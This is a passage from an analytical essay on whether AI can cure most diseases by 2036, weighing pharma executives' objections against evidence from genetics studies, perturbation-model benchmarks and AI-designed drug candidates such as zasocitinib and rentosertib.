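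Amodei's aim of preventing Alzheimer's faces the same difficulty. A prevention trial has to follow healthy people until enough of those not taking the drug fall ill, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a blood test. A drug that restored patients' memory might show its effect within months. Preventing the disease by 2036 may well be harder than curing it, even though prevention sounds more modest.

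Depression fits the definition worst. Doctors diagnose it from symptoms, and no blood test or scan can show that it has gone. Many patients recover fully from an episode, with or without treatment, and about half of those who recover from a first episode later have another. Researchers would have to follow patients for years after treatment ended to tell a cure from a long remission. Many cancers also require a long follow-up, and doctors often wait five years before they speak of a cure. A treatment that patients first received in 2034 might turn out to cure them, but nobody could confirm that in 2036. Amodei similarly notes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the period and not know it yet.

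### What "most diseases" could mean

Amodei has not said how he counts diseases. If each named disease counts equally, whether his forecast comes true depends on rare diseases. Medical catalogues list roughly 7,000 of these, mostly genetic, and they far outnumber common diseases.

Curing half of them in ten years would take 350 new cures a year. At the 2025 pace of 79 new active substances a year, a decade would bring 790, and even if each cured a different rare disease, about 89 percent of the list would remain. The higher success rate that Narasimhan hopes for would raise the total to about 1,200, only a sixth of the list.

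Gene editing might be an exception to this arithmetic, because researchers can aim the same basic tool at different mutations. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor built in about six months for his mutation alone. He improved, though his doctors did not call him cured. If regulators approved the method as a whole instead of each version separately, the number of treatable genetic diseases could grow much faster than the number of new drugs. This is probably the most favourable reading of "most diseases", and it fits the essay, in which Amodei predicted cures for most genetic disease in people alive now.

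Counting patients gives common conditions more weight than rare ones, however mild they are. About two billion people have untreated tooth decay, and a similar number get tension headaches, so advances in dentistry might do more to fulfil the forecast than advances in cancer research. Nobody in the dispute seems to mean this, so a count of cases also needs some measure of severity.

Public health researchers therefore often count years of healthy life lost. They add the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, giving more weight to severe illnesses. Cancer and heart disease matter a great deal on this measure, and most rare diseases matter very little. The four diseases in the roadshow video make up less than half of the total. In the Global Burden of Disease estimates for 2019, cancer, dementia, mental disorders, and heart and circulatory disease including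 stroke caused roughly 30 percent of the healthy years lost worldwide. Their share is higher in rich countries, where people live long enough to develop cancer and dementia. Much of the rest of the worldwide total came from infections, problems around birth, injuries, diabetes and back pain.

### Which versions survive the objections

The executives' objections are strongest against the roadshow sentence read literally, as a claim that four groups of diseases will have nearly disappeared by late 2036. For that to happen, companies would have to find the treatments, test them and bring them to nearly everyone who needs them within ten years. If Yancopoulos is right that AI will not cut development from 15 years to five, most medicines that researchers have not yet begun to develop will come too late. The history of hepatitis C suggests that a disease can also remain common for more than a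 decade after its cure reaches the market, a problem the executives did not raise in their reported remarks.

Yancopoulos's objection is about how long drug development takes. Counting from the arrival of powerful AI moves the forecast's deadline, but development time matters just as much if the count starts in 2029. To answer him, Amodei needs the fourth and fifth premises, on experiments and trials.

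Leiden's objection applies less well to Amodei's prediction. In Ramesh's account, Leiden was rejecting the claim that AI could cure 90 percent of human diseases within seven years. That deadline makes it less likely that he was denying AI could ever cure most diseases. His evidence was that Vertex had tried some 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and been disappointed. Amodei had already answered this kind of evidence. He says the most common misconception about his view is that AI would merely be a tool for analysing data, when he means a system that runs the research itself. Vertex's experience is a good reason to doubt the AI that companies have been selling, but a weaker reason to doubt powerful AI, which none of them had by Amodei's definition.

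The founders' letter is open to few objections because it sets no deadline and doesn't define "within reach." AI could bring cures within reach without any patient being cured by a particular date. Ricks and Topol could probably accept the letter, but it is so vague that hardly anything could prove the founders wrong by 2036.

A forecast of better disease control would also be defensible. The essay's goal for heart disease was only better treatment, which hardly any of the critics would dispute. Some new cures by 2036 are plausible too, and none of the executives ruled them out. But most would come from treatments already in or near human trials, whose targets researchers will have chosen before powerful AI existed, so AI could get only part of the credit.

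The essay's own claim is that biology can move about ten times as fast once powerful AI exists. Objections about trials bear on the later steps of its argument, while Narasimhan's objection is to the third premise. If people understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the body, as Novartis estimates, a lack of knowledge may be holding medicine back more than a shortage of clever researchers. Amodei would answer that clever researchers produce that knowledge.

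## The argument that biology is too poorly understood

Narasimhan estimates that people understand about 5 percent of what goes on in the body, and Ricks says biologists have mapped little of their field. Both are short versions of an argument with three premises.

1. For most diseases, nobody knows the cause in enough detail to choose a target for a cure.
2. The data that would reveal those causes do not exist, because nobody has made the measurements.
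3. AI cannot work out the causes from the data that do exist.

If all three are true, even an extremely intelligent AI could not design cures for most diseases today. Whether it could within ten years also depends on how fast someone can collect the missing data. The trade editor Dogum does not consider this in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. He rules out cures for most diseases within ten years because there is too much in biology that "even superintelligence cannot extrapolate", but a superintelligence that could run experiments would not have to extrapolate everything.

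### How many diseases have a known cause

There seems to be no good count of diseases whose causes are known. It is also hard to say what the other 95 percent in Narasimhan's estimate consists of. The available counts cover treatments. *Sources & Evidence*, from the newsletter deepphenotype, cites a catalogue of 17,080 diseases, 92 percent of which have no approved drug. It also cites an estimate by Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs, that fewer than 22 percent of about 18,000 recognised diseases have an FDA-approved treatment.

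Neither count measures understanding, because a good treatment doesn't require a known cause or always follow from one. Chemists traced sickle cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, but the gene therapy Casgevy came 74 years later. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works.

The premise is much stronger for some diseases than for others. According to an August 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease each come from a single faulty molecule, while cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's do not. "Cancer" alone covers more than 200 diseases. Even a breast tumour affects other organs, because it releases proteins into the blood that prepare them for its spread.

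These are the diseases that Amodei named in the roadshow video. But if every disease counts equally, the premise may well be false, since researchers have already identified the gene responsible for thousands of rare disorders. David Altshuler, Vertex's chief scientific officer, says that when a disease has a known cause but no treatment, it is often because the technology to fix it isn't obvious. AI might help a good deal in finding that technology, even if it never explained Alzheimer's.

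### What knowing the cause is worth

Vertex's history shows how much a known cause can help. Leiden writes in his *Fortune* commentary that when he joined the company in 2009, it had spent two decades on 20 research programmes and produced one breakthrough product. A competitor's better drug made that product obsolete two and a half years later. Vertex then began to work only on confirmed targets, a rule it also applied to the companies and compounds it bought. It looks for causes that researchers have documented in people. In BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy*, Altshuler contrasts this approach with projects "based on mice or cells in a dish".

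The headline of Leiden's commentary puts Vertex's drug-trial success rate at over 70 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the industry. How impressive that is depends on whether the rate counts drugs or individual trials. If 70 percent of the drugs that entered phase 1 won approval, Vertex's rate is about ten times the industry average of 6.7 percent. If 70 percent of individual trials succeeded, a drug that had to pass three in a row would have a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), still well above that average.

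Vertex's record is also a small sample. The company has launched eight drugs since 2011, and several of them act on the same cystic fibrosis protein. Once a company has shown that correcting a protein helps patients, its next drug for that protein is much more likely to succeed.

A much larger study, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes and checked whether people with variants of the target's gene had an unusual risk of the same or a very similar disease. About 7 percent of the pairings had this genetic support. Among the 13,022 pairings that had reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market.

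The ratio rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which result from a fault in a single gene. For common diseases, researchers usually have to compare the DNA of many thousands of people, and they often cannot tell which gene is affected by a stretch of DNA linked to the disease. Genetic support made the most difference in phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether a drug works. This fits Leiden's view that drugs fail because companies choose the wrong target.

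Most of the genetic evidence in the study appeared after the drug programmes had begun, so it mainly shows what companies could have gained by having it earlier. But *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that Mendelian evidence also predicted later successes. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials stopped early were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73).

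Drug programmes with genetic support are still likely to fail. If the ratios from Minikel and colleagues applied to the 6.7 percent industry average, a programme with genetic support would have about a 16 percent chance of approval, and one with Mendelian support about 23 percent. So if Vertex's 70 percent does mean approvals per drug entering phase 1, good genetics can explain only part of it.

These findings weaken the argument that biology is too poorly understood, because a company can greatly improve its odds by understanding one gene, even if most of the body remains a mystery. Much of this genetic knowledge is also unused. Only 4.8 percent of the pairings in active trials had genetic support, and Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested in people about 1.1 percent of all genetically supported pairings. An AI could sort through the rest without waiting for new data.

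But most of these leads are probably poor ones. In type 2 diabetes, four of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of drugs on the market. Large population studies had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020, but only one of those without Mendelian evidence had become the target of a marketed drug. A gene linked to a disease has something to do with it, but a drug may not be able to act safely on the gene's protein, and doing so in an adult may not undo damage that began years earlier.

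Using such leads has also been slow. Programmes that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 to reach approval, according to earlier studies that Minikel and colleagues cite. If AI cut the 13 years to one, the whole path would still take about nine years, which leaves almost no slack in a ten-year forecast.

### The missing data

AlphaFold is the usual example of AI solving a hard problem in biology, and it had exceptionally good data. For decades, biologists had put the protein structures they measured into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a standard format. The developers also knew exactly what the model should produce, a three-dimensional shape, which laboratories could already check. According to the Transformer article, "There is no Cancer Data Bank", and the right treatment for a cancer could be anything from a pill to a living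 cell.

Some of the missing measurements are very hard to make. If a tumour stops responding to a drug, doctors can take a sample, but it shows only some of the cells at one moment. Scientists usually have to kill a cell to measure its contents, so they cannot watch the same cell change. They can follow cells in a dish for longer, but only in isolation from the rest of the body.

The decades of old laboratory records that might help fill part of the gap are often in poor condition, and scientists may never have written down the details that turned out to matter. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) describe a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They attribute this mostly to data on cells that are too thin or, more often, too messy. They quote the chemist and writer Derek Lowe, who says that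 researchers do not know how to clean up such data for AI, or even whether anyone can.

AI optimists make the same complaint. Fidji Simo, a former OpenAI executive who now advises the company part-time, thinks AI could eventually cure all diseases. In Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she argues that in many areas a lack of the right data is a bigger bottleneck than regulation. She co-founded a company that collects such data, so she has a stake in this view, but investors without that particular stake say similar things. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to transform the industry once there is enough data on cells and populations.

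Simo is particularly hopeful about cancer, because decades of spending have produced large collections of tumour genomes, tissue images, scans and patient outcomes. There can still be "no Cancer Data Bank", because these collections are not organised around a single well-defined question with many thousands of checked answers. For complex chronic diseases, Simo says, much of the data does not exist.

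So the claim that the data do not exist is true for many diseases but overstated for cancer. It also describes the present, which could change. Jory Bell, an investor quoted in the Transformer article, now favours companies that work where no dataset exists and have found their own way to create one.

### Vertex's test of 50 AI companies

Leiden said that about 50 AI companies had combed through Vertex's 10,000 compounds without developing an effective drug. This is the most concrete evidence any of the executives gave that AI cannot find drugs in existing data. According to 金融界, he added that companies claiming they could do this were not "real", at least in the experience of Vertex, which had looked at most of them. It is unclear from these remarks whether all 50 carried out a full project.

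The published accounts include no dates. AI tools for chemistry improved so much between 2018 and 2026 that a failure in 2018 would be weak evidence about what is possible now.

They also leave out what Vertex asked the companies to do. If the task was to pick the best of the 10,000 compounds, the set may not have contained a good drug. All 50 companies would then have failed for the same reason, so their failures would count as one piece of evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the companies had tried to design new molecules using what they learned from the set and failed.

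It is also unclear what Leiden counted as success. If he meant an approved medicine, a company that started after 2016 would hardly have had time to produce one, given his own figure of 10 to 15 years from laboratory to approval. If he meant a compound good enough to test in animals, 50 failures would be much stronger evidence against AI.

Above all, there is no comparison with human chemists. Vertex's chemists had presumably studied the same compounds. If the chemists found three drugs, the AI companies did badly, but if the chemists found none, the two groups did equally well.

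Altshuler describes a similar use of AI at Vertex much more favourably. For pain and cystic fibrosis, the company has thousands of molecules and records of how changes to their structure altered their effects. Its scientists use AI to learn from this data and design new molecules. He calls AI "a game changer" but says it wouldn't help much if his staff lacked the expertise and the right laboratory tests. He says developing a drug means getting "500 things" right, and AI can help with only some of them.

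This fits Leiden's statement that AI does not work on its own, and the test probably can't support a stronger conclusion. It provides very little evidence about whether AI can find the causes of disease, since the companies were working on compounds, not targets. Vertex still pays for help with genetics. In November, Genomics Ltd (2026), an Oxford company that analyses human genetic data, announced an extension of its eight-year drug discovery collaboration with Vertex.

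### Predicting how cells respond

Predicting the effects of turning genes up or down is a better test of whether AI can infer biology from existing data. A drug that blocks a protein has roughly the same effect on a cell as turning down the gene for that protein, so a model that could make these predictions would let researchers try out thousands of drug targets on a computer. Several groups have built models to make these predictions, mostly by training them on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells.

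Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven of these models with deliberately crude methods. Their main test used data from other scientists, who had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together in leukaemia cells, then measured the activity of 19,264 genes. The models were given the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs.

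The crude method was to add the two genes' separate effects. If y(A) and y(B) are the activity levels after turning up gene A or gene B alone, and y(0) is the level in untouched cells, all on a logarithmic scale, the prediction for turning up both is y(A) + y(B) − y(0). For example, if A alone raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit and B alone raises it by 0.5, the method predicts a rise of 1.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method.

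Adding the separate effects gives the wrong answer whenever two genes influence each other, for instance when the third gene rises by 0.8 or by 3 instead of 1.5. A good model ought to be most useful in these cases. The researchers found 5,035 of them among 124,000 possible cases, about 4 percent. None of the models was better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change. That method in effect flags an interaction wherever the separate effects add up to a large change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

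In another test, models had to predict the effect of changing a gene when their training data included no changes to that gene. None consistently beat a prediction that simply used the average response to the gene changes in the training data. A simple linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell did best. Training on measurements of undisturbed cells helped very little.

This last result matters most for the argument about biology. The elaborate models were trained on data from millions of cells, but mostly undisturbed ones, and it is hard to learn causes from observation alone. Data from experiments helped even a crude method. This supports the premise that AI cannot infer causes from existing data, but it also suggests that the right experiments could change that.

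Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They used only four datasets and describe all of them as coming from cancer cell lines, which carry many mutations. The models they tested are also older and far smaller than the AI systems of late 2026, so we can't tell from the result what "powerful AI" could infer.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different data. Pfizer researchers Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three leading models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, reports the same pattern on four datasets for a slightly different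 task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tried on other groups.

A serious objection to these comparisons is that a method that always predicts the average can have a small error and still be useless for telling one target from another. This is because most genes barely react to most changes, and many changes set off the same general response. The large models do beat simple methods on some other measures, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". Researchers were still arguing over scoring in autumn 2026, when *AmbiModBench* (2026) and *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) appeared.

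Even a clear win for the models would be only a first step, because they predict gene activity in cells in a dish, not whether a patient will get better.

### Narrow models and language models

Ricks thinks part of the trouble is that people expect too much of the wrong kind of AI. In March, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported on a podcast interview in which he said that language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because their developers trained them on human language. He wanted more models like AlphaFold, built for narrow prediction problems. He argued that one general model is unlikely to learn all of biology because biology, unlike language, does not follow the same rules everywhere. He also said that predicting protein structure is perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery.

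Good evidence supports his preference for narrow models in predicting protein structure. But the models that performed worse than addition were also narrow and trained on biological data. AlphaFold had the Protein Data Bank as well as a narrow task, and a narrow model without good data may do no better than a general one. If Ricks is right that there are a thousand problems of this kind, somebody may have to build a resource like the Protein Data Bank for many of them.

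His low opinion of language models has held up less well. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published five months after the interview, describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins to stick to particular target proteins. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 worked, with successes for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 22 to 35 percent, depending on the set-up, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic gives as typical. People gave Claude long instructions at the start and almost no scientific help afterwards.

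Claude did this by choosing among publicly available narrow models, running them and checking their results. So Ricks was right that narrow models would make the predictions, but a language model could do much of the expert work of using them. The choice between narrow models and language models looks less important than it did in March.

The test provides little evidence about whether biology is too poorly understood, because people chose the targets and most were already well studied. Anthropic notes that small proteins of this type are not a standard kind of drug, and that finding a molecule that binds tightly is only the first step towards a drug.

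### Whether AI can make the missing measurements

If the data do not exist, AI could help produce them, and Amodei expects powerful AI to do so. Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory to try this. It announced one of the lab's first results in *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) on 4 November, the day before the summaries of the executives' remarks came out.

Biologists have known about vaults, a type of hollow particle in cells, since 1986, but nobody knows what they do. A typical human cell probably contains about 10,000 of them. Scientists have suggested that they carry molecules around the cell, protect it from toxins or help the immune system. Mice that lack individual parts of the vault survive, according to the project's scientific paper, *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* (Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues).

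The team hoped to learn more from simpler organisms. With Claude's help, it searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the human vault protein and found them in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, which are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. WATTBA's *Anthropic bepaalt met AI voor het eerst de vorm van een raadselachtig* (2026) reports that the team tried to make 44 of the proteins in test tubes and moved the best 24 into the bacterium *E. coli*. Fifteen of those stayed dissolved instead of clumping, seven formed particles that looked like vaults, and an electron microscope confirmed the shape of four.

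The team studied one of them in detail, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria. Its particle consists of 96 copies of the protein and holds about 25 percent more than the mammalian particle, which has 78 copies. The team enlarged the 96-copy particle by a further 20 percent by duplicating part of the protein.

The whole project took less than four months. Claude and the researchers had a first complete structure after 34 hours of analysis and a final one after about a week, whereas Anthropic estimates that the usual process takes several weeks. But 凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026) reports that Claude designed a faulty plan for growing cells, which delayed the project by two weeks. Claude also skipped standard steps in early image analysis, which produced a defective structure. The human researchers noticed the defect and corrected it.

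The project shows that AI can speed up laboratory work and help produce new data, but it shows nothing about disease. The team does not know what vaults do in human cells, or whether the new ones form in nature, since it made them only in *E. coli*. It suggests using them as capsules to deliver enzymes, but nobody has tested that yet.

The work could still matter for medicine. Athukoralage and colleagues point out that biologists have worked out what some human proteins do by studying their relatives in bacteria. Vaults may also be useful before anyone understands them. *MIT team uses mysterious cell structure to record genetic activity* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how scientists at the Broad Institute use them to store a record of which genes a cell has been using. This partly avoids the problem that measuring a cell usually kills it, and it suggests that some data are missing only because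 nobody has invented the right instrument yet.

Other measurements are slow no matter what instruments researchers use. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives primate lifespan as an example of something that researchers cannot measure at scale. Better robots would not speed this up, because researchers would still have to wait for the animals to age. Kimmel also thinks that robots still struggle with laboratory biology, which requires many small decisions by hand, though better robots might solve that problem.

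Running experiments in parallel helps only up to a point. If one experiment takes two years, a laboratory can fit five rounds into a decade, however intelligent its director. AI could test a thousand ideas in each round instead of ten, and it might choose better ones, but it would still have only four chances to use the results of one round to plan the next.

How much this matters depends on the disease. Bacteria in a dish respond to an antibiotic overnight, so an AI-run laboratory could get through hundreds of rounds of experiments in a year. Alzheimer's develops over a decade or more before the first symptoms, and scientists have to follow people for years to find out which early changes lead to dementia. But UK Biobank, which began recruiting in 2006, has already followed about half a million volunteers for years, and AI may find causes in its records that researchers have missed.

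## What counts as an AI-designed drug, and which candidates are closest to approval

Reporters who covered the executives' remarks in November 2026 noted that the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no approvals as of 18 November, and *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website, listed none as of 25 November.

The FDA has no category for AI-designed drugs. It does not require companies to explain how they came up with a molecule, and its 2025 draft guidance on AI leaves out drug discovery. So the statement that no AI-designed drug has been approved means that no company has won approval for a drug that people generally agree to call AI-designed, and people disagree about the label.

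### Four jobs for AI

AI can contribute to a new treatment in at least four ways.

1. It can find the target, by ranking proteins according to how likely they are to drive a disease. Chemists may then design the drug in the ordinary way.
2. It can generate the molecule, by proposing chemical structures that nobody has made before.
3. It can screen molecules that chemists already have or know how to make, and pick out the most promising for testing.
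4. It can suggest a new use for an existing drug, which is called repurposing.

The word "designed" best fits AI's work on the molecule. But choosing the target may matter more to patients, if Leiden is right that most drugs fail because companies choose the wrong one. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts a drug only if AI chose or designed both the target and the molecule.

At the other extreme, a loose definition could include any submission to the FDA with some AI component. The agency says it has received more than 500 of these since 2016, 凤凰网 reported in August. In many of them, companies used AI to predict how the body handles a drug, choose a dose or control quality in the factory. Hardly anyone would call these AI-designed drugs.

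### Baricitinib, an old drug with a new use

Baricitinib, an arthritis pill sold by Eli Lilly, is the best case for saying that AI has already led to an FDA approval, but AI had no part in designing it. Chemists at the drug company Incyte discovered it, and the FDA first approved it in 2018.

In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, looked for an existing drug that might help against the new coronavirus. They searched a "knowledge graph", a huge database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases. Software had extracted many of these links from scientific papers. A protein called AAK1 helps control the process the virus uses to enter lung cells. The database contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six of the 47 blocked it strongly.

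The team suggested baricitinib because it seemed likely to work at ordinary doses and also reduces inflammation. The team published the suggestion in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020, a week before the disease was named COVID-19.

Trials then supported the suggestion. Among 1,525 hospital patients in one trial, 8 percent of those who took baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13 percent of those who took a placebo. The FDA allowed emergency use in November 2020 and fully approved the drug for the sickest hospital patients in May 2022. Going from suggestion to full approval took only 27 months, partly because doctors already knew a lot about the drug's safety and partly because trials could enroll patients quickly during the pandemic.

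So AI has arguably produced an approved treatment, though not an approved molecule. How much credit the AI deserves is a separate question. Baricitinib seems to save lives mainly by calming an overactive immune system, and doctors tried other anti-inflammatory drugs without advice from AI. BenevolentAI's search focused on keeping the virus out of cells, and there is weaker evidence that the drug does this, so the company may have picked the right drug partly for the wrong reason.

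Drugs like this also gain new uses through routine drug development. In September 2026 the FDA approved baricitinib for adolescents with severe alopecia areata, an immune disease that causes hair loss, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026).

### Zasocitinib and the line between simulation and AI

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a once-daily pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics, a small American company, discovered it with help from the software company Schrödinger. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda now owns the drug.

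Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. AI did not find this target. People born with a less active version of TYK2 are less likely to get psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 blocker called Sotyktu since 2022.

The hard part was finding a compound that blocks TYK2 but not its three close relatives, since drugs that block those as well tend to cause side effects. According to Extrapolations, the team first targeted TYK2's active site, which looks almost the same in all four enzymes, so it had to model how compounds would bind to each of them. Zasocitinib instead binds to a part of TYK2 that regulates the enzyme. In laboratory tests, it was more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the relatives, according to Takeda (2026).

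IntuitionLabs traces the drug to a method called free energy perturbation, which Nimbus and Schrödinger began using on TYK2 in about 2016. Suppose chemists have compound A and want to know whether a slightly different compound, B, would bind more tightly. The software simulates the atoms while gradually turning A into B, once inside the protein and once in water, and calculates the change in free energy each time. The difference between the two results predicts how the binding will change:

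ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

If ΔΔG is −1.4 kilocalories per mole, B should bind about ten times as tightly as A. Chemists can therefore reject many compounds without making them.

This is a physics calculation, whereas most people now use "AI" to mean software that learns from examples. If simulation is enough to make a drug AI-designed, the FDA may have approved the first one in the 1990s, though nobody called it that. Merck's chemists used computer models of an enzyme to help design dorzolamide, a glaucoma eye drop that reached the market in 1995.

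Nimbus combined its simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, so the term "AI-designed" fits zasocitinib better than dorzolamide. But it is hard to say how much of the design came from machine learning.

The people involved also disagree. One of the drug's developers said in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* that the drug binds strongly to TYK2, as the team expected from its "AI design features". Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound his company identified in 2020. His reluctance carries some weight because Nimbus could get a lot of publicity from the term.

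There is much less doubt that the drug works. Takeda compared it with a placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants in 21 countries. The table gives the results at week 16, with the smaller trial first.

| Result | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4%, 69.2% | 10.7%, 12.6% | 32.1%, 29.7% |
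| Score improved by at least 90% | 61.3%, 51.9% | 5.0%, 4.0% | 16.8%, 15.9% |
| Score improved by 100% | 33.4%, 25.2% | 0.7%, 1.1% | 2.9%, 4.3% |

In a separate trial against Sotyktu, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). This comparison is more informative about the drug's design than the placebo trials. Both drugs block the same enzyme, so the choice of target cannot explain the difference. The difference is probably due to the molecule itself, although the doses may also matter.

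In the first 16 weeks, 62.1 percent of patients on zasocitinib had an unwanted medical event, compared with 46.9 percent on placebo and 50.5 percent on apremilast. Most were minor, such as colds and acne. Serious events affected 3.0 percent of patients on zasocitinib, compared with less than 1 percent on placebo and 1.5 percent on apremilast. Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated, but FDA reviewers are likely to examine this gap. The agency already requires its strongest warning on several drugs that block enzymes related to TYK2.

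Zasocitinib controls psoriasis but does not cure it. Of the patients doing well at week 40 who kept taking the pill, more than 90 percent were still doing well at week 60.

In September 2026 the FDA accepted Takeda's application for zasocitinib for priority review. pharmaphorum expects a decision in mid-March 2027, while AIAIAI.FYI says only the first quarter. As of late November the FDA had not approved the drug. If it does, many news outlets will probably call zasocitinib the first AI-designed drug, and the argument about simulation will become much more intense.

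### Rentosertib, with a target and a molecule from AI

Rentosertib is the strongest candidate under the strict definition. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company listed in Hong Kong, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the decline but do not reverse it.

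To find a target, Insilico's software combined measurements from scarred tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and information from papers and patents. It ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among the kinases it considered, a large family of enzymes that drugs can often block. A lead investigator of the later trials says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. People still decided which disease to study and which kinds of protein to consider.

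A second system generated the molecule. Once researchers knew the shape of the relevant part of TNIK, the system proposed molecules that could form a hydrogen bond at a particular spot and fill a deep pocket nearby with a water-repelling piece, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Chemists then made and tested some of them. Insilico says it usually makes only 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

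The project took about 18 months from finding the target to naming a candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico puts the usual time for early drug discovery at two and a half to four years. The paper says a "predictive" AI approach found the target, so only the molecule came from generative AI in the usual sense, though journalists often credit generative AI with both.

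*Nature Medicine* published the phase 2a results in June 2025. The trial mainly tested safety. It randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to 12 weeks of a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 mL (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Lung capacity normally only declines in this disease, so any real increase would be remarkable.

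But the groups were small, with 18 patients on the highest dose and about as many on placebo. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 180 mL, which is plausible for a breathing test that depends on effort, the standard error of the difference would be 180 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or 60 mL. The true benefit could then lie anywhere from about zero to 240 mL. The researchers also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance, although the benefit did tend to rise with the dose.

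Patients on the highest dose were also more likely to drop out than those on placebo. Only 12 of the 18 (67 percent) completed the treatment, compared with 88 percent on placebo, according to *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025). If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average result could overstate the drug's benefit, depending on how the researchers handled the missing measurements.

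Seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver injury or poor liver function. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing fibrosis drug that can harm the liver, so the combination may be part of the problem. Diarrhoea also led some patients to stop. Overall side-effect rates were similar in all the groups, but a third of the highest-dose group did not complete 12 weeks of treatment, and patients would need to take this drug for years.

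Buntz also reports a larger average gain, 187.8 mL, among patients who were not taking standard fibrosis drugs. That figure comes from an even smaller group, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. The researchers cited the small groups, the short follow-up and the all-Chinese patient population as limitations. A trial like this can reveal common side effects and justify a larger trial, but it cannot establish that rentosertib helps patients breathe better for long or live longer.

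Insilico announced the larger trial in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose in September. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks. If the two groups are the same size and individual results vary as much as I assumed above, the standard error will fall from 60 to about 20 mL, small enough to confirm or rule out a benefit like the one in phase 2a.

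The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts if all goes well, which would be between late 2029 and late 2030.

That approval would probably come from China's regulator, since all the phase 3 patients are in China. The FDA gave rentosertib orphan drug status in February 2023, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, published by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the phase 2a trial. Orphan status gives companies financial incentives to work on rare diseases and does not mean a drug works. Insilico has planned a phase 2a trial with 60 patients in the United States. Doctors in China could therefore be prescribing an AI-designed drug before the FDA has approved one.

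### A vaccine with different contents for each patient

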